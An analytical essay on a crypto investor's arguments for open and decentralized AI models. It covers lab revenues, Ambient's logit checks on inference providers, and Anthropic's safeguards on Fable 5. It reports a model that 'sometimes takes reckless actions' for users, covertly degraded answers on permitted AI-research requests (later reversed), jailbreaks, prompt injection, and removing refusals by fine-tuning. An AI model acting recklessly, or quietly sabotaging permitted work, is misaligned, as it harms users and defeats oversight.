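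OpenAI's revenue did stall in the autumn. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and roughly 20% below the company's expectations. Shaughnessy had predicted this kind of disappointment, but the evidence suggests that closed rivals were mostly responsible. Customers disliked GPT-6.2, Anthropic was winning business accounts, and Google's new Neon model was gaining share. Amazon's first open model, Ergo, was also well received, but it came out in December, too late to explain the autumn stall. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅网, 2026) likewise attributes the stall to GPT-6.2 and competition from Anthropic and Google.

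Anthropic is a better test, since it depends heavily on the business customers who have most to gain from a cheaper supplier. *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company's quarterly revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier. By November its annual revenue run rate had reached $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026), though the company warned in its filing that growth might slow. Growth had already slowed in the third quarter, when Anthropic also returned to an operating loss, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Open models may have taken some of the growth that Anthropic would otherwise have had, but they did not stop it.

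Investors have treated the two closed labs very differently. OpenAI lowered the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by early November. Anthropic went public that month at a $1.5 trillion valuation, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), and its shares were trading 45% above the offering price in early December.

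OpenAI's losses are large. 赵 gives a profit margin of about −122%. Landymore reports a third-quarter operating loss of $13.5 billion on revenue of about $10 billion, a margin of −135%. But an operating loss includes the cost of research and training new models, so OpenAI could still make a healthy profit on each metered request, and cutting research would reduce the loss.

Shaughnessy himself gave a reason investors might stay. He said on the podcast that a 1% chance of a $100 trillion payoff from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do any intellectual work people can) would justify enormous spending. The expected value is $1 trillion, and an investor who believes those numbers won't sell just because Kimi is cheaper for summarizing documents. Earlier warnings have also proved wrong. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* called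 Moonshot's Kimi K3 a threat to the labs' backers, but noted that the same columnist had suggested in early 2025 that DeepSeek could be an "extinction-level event" for them. Both labs' revenues then grew greatly.

### Ambient and the problem of the substituted model

If open models win the ordinary work, someone will have to run them, and Shaughnessy's preferred candidate is Ambient, in which Delphi has invested. His June thread describes a network in which GPU owners, called miners, bid to serve a model. The network checks the model's output probabilities to catch anyone who substitutes a different model, and a blockchain settles the payment.

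The check addresses a weakness of buying from strangers. A miner paid to run a large model can save money by running a smaller one, or a compressed copy of the right one with its weights rounded more coarsely, and the customer sees fluent text either way. Travis Good, Ambient's co-founder, told Shaughnessy about a marketplace that tests its providers once a week. On test days the providers all ran at about half their usual speed, and Good suspects they served compressed copies the rest of the time.

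At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose that after "The capital of France is", the genuine model gives "Paris" a probability of 92% and a compressed copy gives it 89%. Both write "Paris", so the difference shows only in the probabilities. Across hundreds of tokens, such differences form a fingerprint that would be hard to fake without running the genuine model. INTELLECT-2 used a similar principle to check its volunteers' work.

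Good says the check is completely secure and has no visible effect on speed. The security claim may be too strong, because honest machines with different chips or software also produce slightly different numbers. The network has to tolerate some variation, so very light compression might go undetected. The check also doesn't stop a miner from reading the customer's request, so Ambient offers encrypted processing inside protected hardware. Coinbase avoided the problem by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers, as any large company can.

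In Shaughnessy's own example, Ambient's quoted price only matched the model's listed price, but he expects competition to push it down. Good says small GPU operators earn margins of about 10% by renting out their machines and could earn 40 or 50% by serving models, which leaves room for discounts. Miners would also receive newly issued Ambient tokens in addition to the customer's payment. Shaughnessy suggested that a miner who valued those tokens might serve a dollar's worth of inference for 90 or 95 cents.

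That discount would also be a subsidy, though a much smaller one than OpenAI's. Ambient's token holders would pay for it, as OpenAI's investors subsidize its heavy subscribers.

Good said that Ambient was handling 10 to 15 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter, up from 10 million under its first design, and was usually the top-ranked provider there for Kimi 2.7. At the prices and mix of tokens in the Kimi example, that volume would bring in roughly $4 million to $7 million a year, less than a ten-thousandth of Anthropic's annual revenue rate. This is an early figure, because Ambient had yet to launch its full network. The usage shows that people will buy open-model inference from Ambient, though they could buy the same model from many other companies.

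### What if China stops giving weights away?

Shaughnessy said his argument "dies if China goes closed source". He can see why it might, observing on the podcast that Chinese developers like Zhipu make very little money from their models because American cloud companies download the weights and collect the revenue. Such a developer could keep its next model to itself or license it privately to a few providers for a share of their sales.

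Shaughnessy replies that American open labs and providers that own GPUs would fill the gap. Providers have a good motive, because free models bring in customers for their machines. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed a public letter supporting open-weights models in 2026, and Axios suggested that they see such models as a source of demand. Amazon, which rents out computing on a vast scale, then released Ergo, which matches his prediction, though it is only one model from one company.

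Good's answer was that training keeps getting cheaper. He put the cost of GLM 5.2 at $25 million and imagined a comparable model costing $5 million a year later. Developers who became famous through open models might then close them, but newcomers could afford to train and release their own. This works if customers are content with a fixed level of ability. If they want a model that stays a few months behind the frontier, newcomers must train increasingly capable models, and the cost of doing that may not fall.

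The condition has held so far. Zhipu released GLM 5.2's weights in June 2026 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use them commercially, and in December the best open-weights models were still Chinese. Private licensing would be the more awkward outcome for Ambient. An ordinary cloud company could sign a contract, guard the weights and pay the developer its share, but Ambient wants anyone with a suitable GPU to be able to join, and it can't expect strangers to keep the weights secret.

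## Openness against restrictions

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back. Ambient depends on this because it serves open models from strangers' machines. Shaughnessy has also argued that openness makes AI safer, but what he means by "safer" has changed. In January 2024 he meant that outsiders could check an open model for bias and other faults, while in June 2026 he meant that nobody could take a model on Ambient away from its users. Users have reason to want both, but neither would stop someone from using a capable model to build a weapon.

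### Auditing an open model

In his 2024 essay for Delphi Digital, Shaughnessy called crowdfunded open models "the safest path forward" because anyone could audit them in real time. He accepted that auditing would be hard for ordinary people and suggested they hire a person or an AI to do it.

Shaughnessy's example is an AI jury that gives longer sentences to defendants with unusually spelled names. An auditor could invent a thousand cases, change only the name in each, and compare the sentences. The same test works on a closed model through its paid interface, but the company might alter the model the next day. With the weights, an auditor can repeat the test on exactly the same model for years and can retrain a copy to see whether the bias goes away.

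Looking at the weights directly is much less informative, because no single weight means "lengthen the sentence". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify which groups of artificial neurons produce a given answer, and they can do this in a closed lab too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one closed model, says the model sometimes takes reckless actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model and found signs that it recognized those actions as transgressive. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis unless Anthropic gives them access to the weights. This is a good argument for openness, though a narrower one than Shaughnessy's.

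He also wanted proof that developers had built a model as they said and that nobody had interfered with a user's request. Nobody can verify how a model was built from its weights alone, because they come without the training data. Using a crypto network in 2024 didn't rule out interference either. Shaughnessy wondered in the essay whether Bittensor's text-generation subnet was just passing prompts to ChatGPT or Google's Bard, and said he didn't know.

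An audit protects people only if somebody acts on its findings. A company can correct a fault in a closed model for every user at once. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but anyone who downloaded the old one can keep using it.

### Shipping "without the bureaucracy"

Shaughnessy also argued in the essay that crypto networks could move faster than closed companies, which he said "keep getting sued" and keep weakening their models over moral and ethical concerns. Crypto networks, he wrote, could launch "without the bureaucracy and simply win".

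Shaughnessy was combining two kinds of delay, one from lawsuits and one from ethical review. His plan to pay people for their data would reduce the risk of lawsuits, although reaching agreements with that many people would also be slow. A network could avoid ethical review only by skipping it, which would be a loss to anyone who thinks the review is useful. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, estimates in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic held Fable 5 back for more than two months after finishing its training. Anthropic's tests on the model led it to add new limits on advanced biology. A network that skipped such tests would have launched the model sooner, but without those limits.

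The closed labs have also kept their lead despite review. In June 2026, Lambert called Fable 5 "definitely the smartest model available to the general public", even though he was criticizing Anthropic at the time.

### "Nerfed by an AI lab"

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners may use, but separate programs called classifiers screen requests for risky subjects. When a classifier detects a question about cybersecurity or biology, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user.

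Anthropic at first chose to make Fable's answers to requests about building frontier language models worse without telling users. According to the original system card, which Lambert quotes, Anthropic could rewrite the user's prompt, add "steering vectors" (numbers that shift the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or fine-tune a small part of the model. The limit covered work on pretraining, AI chips and "distributed training infrastructure", which Nous and Prime Intellect both build.

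Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of protest, the company made it visible and apologized for "the wrong tradeoff", Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Under the revised policy, the apps switch to Opus and notify the user. Developers who use the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to fall back to another model automatically.

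Anthropic says it worries about speeding up other developers whose models would be as dangerous as its own but might have weaker safeguards, though it says it is uncertain how severe that risk is. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so the limit also protects its business. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, considers both motives legitimate but calls the secrecy a serious mistake.

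Travis Good raised the episode in his July interview with Shaughnessy on The Delphi Podcast. Good accused Anthropic of "silently sabotaging" research, and he thought the visible version was sabotage too. Shaughnessy complained about access instead. He said he was excited about Ambient partly because its users would not be "nerfed by an AI lab", and later said that American labs were giving customers "nerfed versions of Fable".

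Shaughnessy's complaint is strongest against the hidden limit. A researcher who unknowingly receives a deliberately poor answer may waste days on it or draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment, whereas one who sees a notice can try another model. Running an open model on one's own hardware removes this risk, because the developer can't change a copy it doesn't control. Buying access to the same model from an inference provider brings back some of the risk, which is why Ambient checks its miners' output.

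Shaughnessy also found it "odd" that Anthropic had made its name on safety and still couldn't solve prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The problem is unsolved, but Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a test of it by the security company Gray Swan. Open models are vulnerable to the same attack.

### Models that "can't be turned off"

On 12 June, three days after Fable's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals inside or outside the country from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure compliance. Willison (2026), who ran a script to detect the cutoff, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time that day.

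Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order. In a statement Willison quotes, it said officials had given only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and that other companies' models could do the same things. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to plan for interruptions. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had restored access by 1 July.

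On 15 June, during the outage, Shaughnessy posted that applications on Ambient are "naturally safer" because the models "can't be turned off". The order shut out customers who had done nothing wrong, including the Americans it didn't cover, and would have disrupted any company that had just moved its work to Fable. A similar order to one company could not withdraw an open model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

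Even so, Ambient can't promise that a particular model will always be available on its network. Good told Shaughnessy that Ambient concentrates on two models at a time, one large and one small, chosen for their popularity and ability. If it replaces one, an application built on the old model will have to change models or find another host. A government could also order the GPU owners in its jurisdiction to stop. The weights would still exist, but customers might have to find new machines quickly.

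The larger difficulty is that people sometimes need to turn a model off. If testers found that Fable could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, Anthropic could withdraw it within hours, as it did on 12 June. If they found the same ability in an open model, everyone with a copy would have to delete it, and people who wanted to make the virus would refuse.

Shaughnessy described a more extreme case in his 2024 essay, where he predicted that artificial general intelligence would use crypto because it would have no bank account, and would build more decentralized AI "outside the control of the Fed or an OpenAI board". He allowed that this future might be utopian or dystopian, and in the dystopian version people would badly want an off switch.

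### The case for keeping weights closed

In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, six teams had 16 hours to plan a defense of rice crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Six teams are too few to measure the effect precisely, and the task was defensive and done only on paper. But if a model can make up for scarce expertise in protecting crops, it may do the same for someone who wants to attack them.

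The model also made arithmetic mistakes and had trouble producing new ideas, and its first plans were often too optimistic. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace most world-class experts, but judged that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and couldn't rule out significant help to people with only basic technical training. Anthropic benefits commercially when people distrust freely available rivals, so its warnings deserve some suspicion. But it also limited its own product because of these findings, which annoyed paying customers.

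Anthropic considers the risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons low but not negligible with its protections in place. These include classifiers that check incoming requests, vetting of people exempted from the classifiers, a rapid response to new jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. All of them depend on Anthropic keeping the model on machines it controls. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-funded state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unprotected biology capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. Publishing the weights would give everyone that access.

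Mike McCormick, who founded the AI-safety funder Halcyon Futures, described a wider set of defenses in the Delphi Podcast episode *Mike McCormick*, released on 9 October 2025. Developers can leave data on viruses out of the training data. They can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, have testers attack it, and catch jailbreaks as they happen. Governments can stockpile masks and prepare to develop vaccines quickly.

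Publishing a model's weights weakens some of these defenses, though not masks and vaccines. A person running the model at home can leave out the classifier. The fine-tuning that people use to customize open models can also remove refusals. Leaving dangerous data out of training should last longer, since prompting can't retrieve what the model never learned, but someone who has the missing material can train the model on it.

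In the same interview, Shaughnessy wondered whether the final solution to misuse might be for an AI to simulate the consequences of each answer before showing it to the user. That would require a check between the model and the user. OpenAI or Anthropic could add one, but anyone who downloaded an open model could remove it.

### Replies from the open side

The best reply concerns who gets to decide. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while hindering everybody else. In his view, that lets the frontier advance and worsens the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's project to develop an AI scientist, complained that the limits would hinder people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model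 we’ve ever seen* reports that critics feared for academic research more generally.

Lambert argues that safety depends on many people outside the leading labs understanding the technology. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense earlier in 2026 also suggested to him that governments would eventually want powerful AI to be either open or under their own control. Of the two, he thinks an open ecosystem is far safer.

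Shaughnessy shares the worry about concentrated power. He told McCormick that although he is a "free market economy capitalist", people "really don't get a vote" on which AI model wins except through what they buy and use. But power can be spread out without publishing weights. McCormick hoped for a stable balance among five or ten organizations with roughly equal models, all of which could be closed. This would prevent a monopoly while still allowing a developer to withdraw a dangerous model. It would do much less for independent researchers, who would still need permission to inspect the models.

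Open models also trail the best closed ones, which gives defenders time. In the McCormick interview, Shaughnessy guessed that Chinese models were about six months behind. Anthropic used its lead to help defenders by giving Mythos 5 first to partners who protect critical software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. Releasing open models does less harm if they always arrive after such flaws are fixed.

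This is a stronger argument for delay than for no limits. With a six-month lag, a downloadable equivalent of Fable 5 would arrive around December 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, still describes safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, so the company had not decided by then that the danger had passed. Six months may be long enough to repair a web browser, but it is very little time to prepare for a new disease.

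### Training that regulators can't easily find

Decentralized training poses a different problem for governments, because a rule on training powerful models is easiest to enforce when the work happens in a few large buildings. Officials can see who buys thousands of chips and who needs a new power connection, and they can inspect the site. The 16,000 GPUs that Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model would draw about 16 megawatts at a kilowatt each. Split among 1,000 sites, they would draw about 16 kilowatts at each one, which is easy to overlook. If the sites were in different countries, no single government could inspect them all, and it might be unclear who counted as the developer.

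The threat is modest so far, because runs over the internet are still far smaller than frontier runs. Internet runs have also been easy to find, since Prime Intellect and Nous are companies with offices and investors, and they announce their runs to attract participants. A secret run would have to recruit thousands of machines without attracting attention. Regulators could still make rules for whoever coordinates a run or sells the chips, but they would learn less from inspecting large data centers than they do now.

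### What Shaughnessy thinks of the danger

Shaughnessy takes the danger more seriously than his slogans suggest. In his 2024 essay, he wrote that the power of ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney "initially terrified" him. In the McCormick interview, he placed himself in neither the accelerationist nor the safety camp and said the race with China made him uncomfortable. He worried that one side might go too far and start a nuclear war, and that regulation might "demolish" creativity. He said that some restriction encourages creativity but too much leaves people with nothing. He mentioned penicillin as something harmful that became very useful. He thought slowing down was "out of the question".

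McCormick guessed that staff at the leading labs might put the chance of AI having catastrophic consequences within a decade at about 20%. Shaughnessy replied that he had heard roughly the same figure at an Anthropic happy hour about six months earlier. He gave no estimate of his own.

By July 2026 he accepted that some systems should not be available to everybody. He told Good that companies need to make money from artificial general intelligence "but we can't trust everyone with it". He suggested keeping the most powerful model private and using it to secure weaker public ones, but said that this felt "a little dicey" too. He has not said how capable a model must be before its developer should keep the weights private. Without that threshold, his caution about the most powerful systems is hard to reconcile with his enthusiasm for models that nobody can turn off.

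He also does not appear to have taken a public position on any specific AI law or on proposals to limit Chinese models. Lambert reports serious discussion in Washington about acting against Chinese developers accused of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. Shaughnessy asked Good whether the Chinese labs were innovating or "distilling and stealing", and said that the DeepSeek papers he had read showed real innovation. He also worried that if restrictions on American models continued, China would release better ones. He supposed this would be "not bad because they're open source", though America would lose its advantage. Delphi also has money at stake, since limits on Chinese models could force Ambient to drop Kimi.
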